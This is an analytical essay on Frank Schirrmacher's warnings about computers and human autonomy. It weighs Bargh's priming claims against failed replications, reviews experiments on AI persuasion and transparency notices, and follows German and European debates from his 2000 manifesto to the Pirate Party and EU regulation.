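Schirrmacher was gloomier in private. After his death, the FAZ and Edge published a tribute in which Dyson quoted some of Schirrmacher's emails. In one from 2009, Schirrmacher asked whether the financial crisis was "the first event where the machines have taken over". He had just had lunch with the German finance minister to find out how far computers were to blame. The minister told him that for five days nobody could explain what was happening or predict what would come next. Schirrmacher added that everything had depended on the computers.

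The story of the crisis supports Schirrmacher's fear of dependence on machines much better than his fear of prediction. In the interview he worries about machines that predict too well, but in the crisis people depended on machines and nobody could predict anything.

In another email, Schirrmacher suggested that people might change before machines become intelligent. By adopting the computer's signals, instructions and distractions, a person may come to address his "inner self" in the way the computer addresses him. "Before the machines take over, man is surrendering," he wrote. This route to the loss of freedom is in some ways more plausible than one based on prediction, because no machine has to know what anyone will do. People only have to get used to giving themselves orders in the form of alerts and to-do lists, and forget that they ever thought in any other way. Schirrmacher gave no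 evidence that this was happening. Dyson replied in the tribute that man would not surrender without a fight, and that Schirrmacher had been leading it.

### Bathing in primes

Bargh added knowledge of what causes people's behaviour, which Schirrmacher's argument lacked. He worked on priming, the claimed effect of a cue, often unnoticed, on what a person then thinks or does. He thought this research showed that people are "rather easy to influence and predict" once one knows the cues. He worried that researchers were compiling an "atlas of unconscious influences", a growing list of which situations make people do what. Artificial agents might one day search this list and use it in real time to make a person think, feel or behave as the agents' owners wished. He said advertisers were already doing this crudely, and cited his own finding that television snack advertisements made viewers eat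 nearly 50 percent more. Information overload in individuals did not much trouble him, because the brain discards most of what it senses within half a second.

According to Bargh, the atlas was growing quickly because priming experiments were easy to run. Earlier psychologists had needed actors and elaborate deceptions to make people aggressive or cooperative, but now even fairly untrained undergraduates could get results.

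Kahneman found the connection with Bargh interesting. He wrote that people surrounded by information no longer know where their thoughts come from or whether they are their own, and that in Bargh's view "we are bathing in primes". He was less sure that this changes what it is like to be human. The only teenagers he knew well were his grandchildren, who read much less than he did and searched much better, but did not seem very different. He had only "a vague sense" of why Schirrmacher thought it dangerous to lose the notion of free will, and compared that worry to the old idea that psychoanalysis had weakened the hold of morality.

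Schirrmacher's argument from prediction was poor, but his fear of control was reasonable if Bargh was right about the atlas. That depends largely on whether the cues work.

### The students who did not slow down

In Bargh's most famous experiment, from 1996, he and two colleagues gave students scrambled sentences to put in order. Some students' sentences included words associated with old age, such as "wrinkles", "grey" and "Florida", and these students then walked more slowly down the corridor. The effect was very large, about 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations in two studies with thirty students each. Even if the effect were real, it would not abolish free will. According to *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon*, effects of this kind seem to restrict the scope of free will. Here the restriction is small, because the students still decided to leave and where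 to go, and the words affected only their pace.

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, timing them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words did not walk more slowly. They took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39.

They then recruited ten people to run the experiment on fifty new students, telling half of these experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and the other half to expect faster walking. When the experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors showed that the primed students did walk more slowly, taking 6.95 seconds against 6.52. When the experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors showed no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches showed the primed students walking faster. The experimenters'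 expectations had affected both the students' walking and the timekeeping.

Bargh replied in a blog post, which he later took down, that his original experimenter had not known which students had received which words. That would rule out the experimenter's expectations as the cause of the original result, but it does not explain why the larger and better-timed study found no effect. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, combines the fifteen tests of the effect available by 2012. After a correction for unpublished failures, the average effect is 0.42 standard deviations, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.71. The effect might have been substantial or absent, so Bargh had far less reason for confidence than he thought.

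Kahneman featured priming prominently in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he wrote a widely circulated letter to Bargh and other priming researchers. As Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming* recounts, he called himself a "general believer" but warned of "a storm of doubt" caused by fraud, failed replications and unpublished negative results. He asked the specialists to settle the matter by replicating their findings together, but they never did. By 2017, according to Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026), he had distanced himself from strong claims about priming and regretted relying on small studies.

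Priming still has defenders. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies, found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and concluded that the effect is real. But their estimate depends heavily on assumptions about missing studies. Most of their corrections reduce it to between 0.15 and 0.29, while one that assumes researchers hid most results other than significant successes reduces it to 0.03. Only three of their 224 reports described preregistered studies, and those studies found no effect on average. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) adds an objection that matters more for Bargh's fear. In 84 percent of the results, people could see the cue, and in most cases nobody had carefully checked whether they had guessed its purpose, so the average is weak evidence about influence outside awareness.

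*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis, avoids the problem of missing studies by looking only at attempts to repeat earlier experiments closely. It found 70. When one of the original authors took part, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002.

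The original researchers may have understood delicate conditions that others missed, or they may have been biased. Which is true matters little to the fear of manipulation, because a machine cannot manipulate strangers with an effect that only its discoverers can produce. Most of the effects in Bargh's atlas do not occur reliably. He saw the ease of the experiments as a strength, but it helped to fill the atlas with small, untrustworthy studies.

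### Persuasion in the open

*Priming Intelligent Behavior* notes that before priming became fashionable, psychologists generally thought the best way to change what people do was to change their conscious beliefs and intentions. Machines are now very good at changing those beliefs and intentions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people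 to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came mainly from producing more information faster. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it. This is very different from Bargh's agent, whose advantage comes from information about a person's hidden triggers.

These experiments support one part of the fear, that machines can steer people. Machines can change what large numbers of people think and what they do with their money, and they do it better than skilled humans. But the machines worked mainly by supplying information, and after the failed replications, cues that people don't notice seem much less effective. None of this supports the claim that people lack free will. A person who changes his mind after hearing arguments is using the faculty that Pinker described. He can still be misled, because the information may be one-sided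 or false, and few people can check it as fast as a machine writes it.

It also matters whether people know what the machine is meant to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on sixty British policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them reduced its effect on all sixty issues, by an estimated two points or more. Carr had worried that people would no longer be able to tell their own intentions from implanted ones. In this experiment, a short on-screen notice helped them keep their own opinions.

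## What did Schirrmacher think Europe had at stake?

In 2000, Schirrmacher complained that Europeans took too little interest in computers and genetics. He still thought so in 2009, but by then he also feared that computers were undermining a European idea of what a person is.

### The wake-up call

In *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech* (2000), his manifesto in the FAZ of 23 May, Schirrmacher imagined a European intellectual resentfully struggling with a new word processor. Such people, he wrote, had experienced the new age as a "retraining program", from typewriter to computer and from computer to internet. They therefore saw it as one more appliance, like the car or the refrigerator, while people elsewhere were "busy programming our future". Hardly anyone in Germany had heard of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted that computers would surpass the human brain within a lifetime.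 In the fuller version, published in Brockman's email newsletter *Edge 71* (2000), Schirrmacher adds that the public had treated the decoding of the human genome as a case for the Patent Office.

Much of the manifesto consists of admiring sketches of Americans. In one, Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's research strategist, gave the thirty-year-old Ben Goertzel fifteen minutes in the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria in New York to talk about his work. Goertzel was building an artificial intelligence, a "baby" that would learn about files instead of flowers. Schirrmacher compared the scene to the Paris cafés of the 1950s, where travellers went to see Sartre, and said that they now had to go to New York. He wanted Europe to supply more than despair and "Western melancholy", and to help "write the code for tomorrow".

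Schirrmacher was not always careful in explaining computing himself. The English text says there are 10 to the power of 20 ways to arrange 59 objects, and that this is roughly the number of protons and neutrons in the universe. The correct figure is about 10 to the power of 80. The mistake may be a typist's, but it weakens his appeal to take computing seriously.

Two people who replied on Edge doubted that Germany was asleep. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, thought it more alert than most countries. Sebastian Schnitzenbaumer, who ran a Munich software company, found the manifesto "a bit biased" because it left out young German entrepreneurs. His firm had just signed a deal to put the Bavarian government's forms online. He blamed the generation of 1968, the former student rebels who now ran the country's institutions and, in his view, distrusted all optimism. His contract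 is good evidence that Germans could build things, but Schirrmacher was complaining mainly about intellectuals.

The FAZ had begun its new programme five weeks before the manifesto, with an interview about gene patents titled *Dies ist ein Handelskrieg* (2000) ("This is a trade war"). Schirrmacher and a colleague interviewed Craig Venter, whose company was sequencing the human genome. In early June the paper reprinted an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy on why the future might not need human beings. On 27 June it filled six pages of the Feuilleton with the letters A, C, G and T, the last stretch of Venter's sequence. The headline was "Craig Venter's last words", according to the Süddeutsche obituary that Edge excerpted.

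Printing those pages signalled that the genome now belonged in the arts section, though nobody could read them or learn any biology from them. The philosopher Peter Janich used that day's FAZ as an example in *Metaphern in der Genomforschung*. He objected to the word "decoding", which makes sense only if a person has first put something into code. His objection also applies to Schirrmacher's phrase "spelling of life".

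Hermes (2000) was ruder in *Avantgarde spielen*, published in the left-wing weekly Jungle World. He said that the FAZ had been repeating the same two names for weeks, "Kurzweil and Joy, Joy and Kurzweil", and nagging Germans about what America already had. He added that it ignored a decade of German debate, much of it in the art world, such as the 1993 "Posthuman" exhibition in Hamburg. He was right that a newspaper can come to a subject late and then criticize everyone else for missing it, but he exaggerated about the names. Brockman's list of FAZ authors also includes the neuroscientist V.S. Ramachandran and the biologists Patrick Bateson and James Watson.

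Schirrmacher at least continued the argument that August in *Beyond 2001* (2000), where he took up a thirty-page rejoinder to Joy by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He noted that Freitas's calculations showed how to recognise tiny self-copying robots if they started multiplying out of control, but did not settle whether such robots were feasible. By then other papers had noticed the arts pages' new interest in science. Edge's *The Victory of the Third Culture (Der Sieg der dritten Kultur)* (2000), a translated German press article, describes this interest as present "above all" in the FAZ.

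### A clash with European thought

Nine years later Schirrmacher told Brockman that computing, as a "brain technology", clashed "in a very real way" with the European history of thought. He never explains the clash, but he mentions "the concept of the European self, to take oneself seriously" while describing how each piece of information online drives out the one before. He seems to think that European philosophers pictured a person who weighs things up over time and decides what matters, and that people who leave this to software are ceasing to be that kind of person.

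This does not seem especially European, since Americans have read Kant too. Computing also has roots in European thought. Dyson had pointed out in his reply to the manifesto that Leibniz described a binary calculating machine in 1679, with marbles dropping through open gates to represent ones. In 2000 Schirrmacher himself had quoted Lanier's prediction that thinking machines would one day use "the software written by Kant and Heidegger". By 2009 he was treating the philosophers as victims of the computer industry rather than contributors to it.

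Morozov shared Schirrmacher's unease and gave a better reason for Europeans to feel it. He doubted that democracy could survive the conformism he expected from social networks, and wrote that Europeans have "too much painful history" behind them to take more chances. His argument is based on Europe's twentieth-century history and doesn't depend on a special European theory of the self.

Schirrmacher complained that the big companies were all American "except SAP", the German maker of business software. He said Germans were not very good at inventing, or at getting people to study computer science, and had long been arrogant about technology. He most regretted that Germany had no "computationally-minded intellectual" like Hillis, who built computers and also joined in general debate. He admired some Germans, chiefly Gigerenzer, the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger and the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk,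 and he thought German lawyers were doing interesting work on copyright. But he said there was no real German conversation about technology and human thought.

Schirrmacher tends to treat Europe's lack of computing companies and its lack of intellectuals who write about computing as one problem. But SAP developed in Germany without any help from the Feuilleton, and a country with many brilliant essayists on computing might still buy all its software from California. More such essayists would still have helped Germans understand what they were buying, though that is a smaller benefit than having the companies.

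Schirrmacher attributed Germany's delay to the age of its population. In the fifties and sixties Germany was a young society and adopted American influences very fast. By 2009 it was ageing. People then in their forties and fifties had had few children and had them late, so the generation that grew up with computers was small and only just arriving. This explanation is kinder than Schnitzenbaumer's attack on the generation of 1968, because it attributes the delay to demographics instead of character. But age cannot fully explain the delay, since Japan had an even older population and had taken to the mobile internet years before Germany did.

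### Reviewing software like books

Schirrmacher's one concrete proposal in the interview was that newspapers should have sections that review software, or at least its structures. Shakespeare and Kafka, he said, translated society into literature, and now somebody had to translate what happens in software. His own pages reviewed books about technology but ignored the programs, though he called these the texts "which somehow write our life today". He admitted that Google's closed code was an obstacle to such reviews.

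McAfee was alarmed by the thought of reading such reviews next to a notice of the new John Cheever biography. She opens her fridge each morning knowing only that it is "pleasingly cold", and had always considered not needing to know how things work one of the pleasures of civilization. She had once learned MS-DOS and some HTML, but they were now practically useless to her. Her only request about a computer was "just show me what it does."

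Rushkoff took the opposite view. He wrote that people using a calculator at least know what they are asking for, but with newer machines "we don't even know what we are asking our machines to do". He wanted users to have some idea of how the devices were programmed and, ideally, some say in it.

McAfee is right that hardly anyone needs to read source code, but her comparison with a fridge is a poor one, and Schirrmacher had already rejected it in the manifesto. The owner of a broken fridge notices when the milk goes sour, whereas the user of a search engine that leaves out the best page never learns that the page existed. People also don't need to understand fridges, because somebody else has tested them. Rushkoff saw this difference, but his remedy would do little about it, since a user who had learned to program still could not look inside Google.

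A good reviewer could learn a lot about a program without seeing its code. She could run the same search from ten different accounts, compare the results, and report what the program favours and what it hides. That would roughly meet McAfee's request to be shown what the program does. So the closed code was a smaller obstacle than Schirrmacher thought, and the exchange supports a modest version of his proposal.

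He came closest to carrying it out in October 2011. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had obtained a spying program that the state was secretly installing on people's computers, and had reconstructed its code. Schirrmacher (2011) explains in *Code Is Law* that the hackers concluded the program could do things the law forbade and was so badly made that outsiders could take control of an infected computer and plant false evidence on it. He gave the whole Sunday Feuilleton to the story, including page after page of the code. He was most disturbed by a function that took a screenshot every second while someone was writing. Because people delete sentences before sending a message, anyone with the screenshots could follow their thinking as well as read what they sent.

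Most readers probably understood these pages no better than the genome, but this time the paper also printed an analysis of what the code did and why it mattered. The hackers had also dealt with the problem of closed code, at least for a program small enough to take apart.

### The Pirates and Lanier's forecast

Schirrmacher believed that the Germans who thought in terms of computation had founded a political party, the Pirates. It began with computer scientists worried about copyright and won two percent of the vote in the federal election of September 2009. He expected it to influence the other parties and saw it as a sign that a generation raised on computers was "taking the stage and changing society".

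Lanier expected much worse, writing that the Pirates would "only thrive briefly before they have super-empowered more fanatical groups", because the open, anonymous internet they wanted suited partisan passions perfectly. The Bundestag's *Wahlergebnisse nach Parteien* (2025) lists the Pirates' later results, shown here beside those of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013.

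| Federal election | Pirate votes | Pirate share | AfD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 847,870 | 2.0% | – |
| 2013 | 959,177 | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 2017 | 173,476 | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 169,923 | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| 2025 | 13,800 | 0.0% | 20.8% |

Lanier was right that the Pirates would thrive only briefly. Their best years fell between the first two elections. According to Safekipedia's *Pirate Party Germany*, a children's encyclopedia entry, the party won almost nine percent in Berlin in 2011, had lost all its seats in state parliaments by 2017, and lost its seat in the European Parliament in 2024. By 2025 it was on the ballot in only three of the sixteen states.

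Vote totals don't show who switched parties or why, so the last column doesn't confirm the rest of Lanier's forecast. Between 2013 and 2017 the Pirates lost about 786,000 votes and the AfD gained 3.8 million. Even if every lost Pirate voter had gone to the AfD, which is very unlikely, that would explain only a fifth of the gain. Lanier's point was about the kind of internet the Pirates wanted, and a party that never won a seat in the Bundestag had little chance to bring it about. Fanatics may well have benefited from anonymous networks, but they would have had those networks even if nobody had ever voted Pirate.

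Schirrmacher's forecast is just as hard to judge. The generation he saw emerging did not stay with the Pirate Party. Ministers from the large parties did take up digital questions within a few years, but his own newspaper, the FAZ, contributed at least as much to that as the Pirates did.

### From catching up to fighting back

After 2009 Schirrmacher worried less about Europeans who ignored American technology and more about the companies that sold it. In April 2014 the FAZ printed *Why we fear Google* (Döpfner, 2014), an open letter to Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, who had recently written in the paper. Mathias Döpfner ran Axel Springer, one of Europe's largest publishers, and admitted that his company depended on Google. The media scholar Volker Lilienthal later called his words courageous. They also served the interests of his firm and the FAZ, because publishers were fighting Google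 over copyright and advertising money. Two weeks later the FAZ printed *Dark Google* (Zuboff, 2014), which had no such interest behind it. Shoshana Zuboff, an American economist, compared the public to frogs in slowly warming water and called Google "a new absolute power".

The debate soon reached the government. According to *Stellen Google, Amazon Facebook & Co. wirklich die marktwirtschaftliche Ordnung zur Disposition?* (2014), the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, warned that "information capitalism" was putting the market economy in question and called for a new economic policy.

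Schirrmacher died that June. In *High tech peace will need a new kind of humanism*, Lanier says he accepted the German book trade's Peace Prize the same year partly in Schirrmacher's honour. In the autumn of 2016, the Rudolf Augstein Foundation held a one-day symposium in Schirrmacher's memory. The speakers included Morozov, the computer scientist Constanze Kurz, and Martin Schulz, who soon became the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor.

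The volume that came out of it, *Reclaim Autonomy* (2017), covers democracy, the power of digital companies and the effect of technology on thought. In his foreword the editor, Jakob Augstein, argues that Schirrmacher, who was no leftist, had ended up with a left-wing project, defending human autonomy against the market. He also reports Schirrmacher's boldest idea for Europe, to build its own networks beyond the reach of the big American companies. Augstein compares this to the moon landing and thinks it would be cheaper to make American firms obey European law. Morozov's essay explains that politicians had not done even that because the companies' free or very cheap services had become a kind of private welfare state. A town that can't pay for its buses, for example, has good reason to let Uber in.

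Kreye (2018), in *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, praised the book but thought nobody could claim Schirrmacher's inheritance, because the debates had moved on from bright or dark futures to "a brutal present". He wrote that Schirrmacher's legacy at the FAZ was "very conspicuously diminished". Kreye edited the rival arts pages, so he was not a neutral judge, but the fact that another publisher produced the memorial symposium supports his claim.

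Augstein suggested fining companies two percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, and complained that nothing had happened. He was too gloomy, because the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the year before the book appeared, and since May 2018 authorities have been able to fine a company up to four percent. He also quotes Heiko Maas, then justice minister, who wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the inspectors who check German cars. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for checking high-risk systems before they go on sale, though the makers may carry out many of these checks themselves. Such laws have given Europeans some control over software that American companies mostly write, but Europeans have done much less about Schirrmacher's older complaint that they write so little of it themselves.
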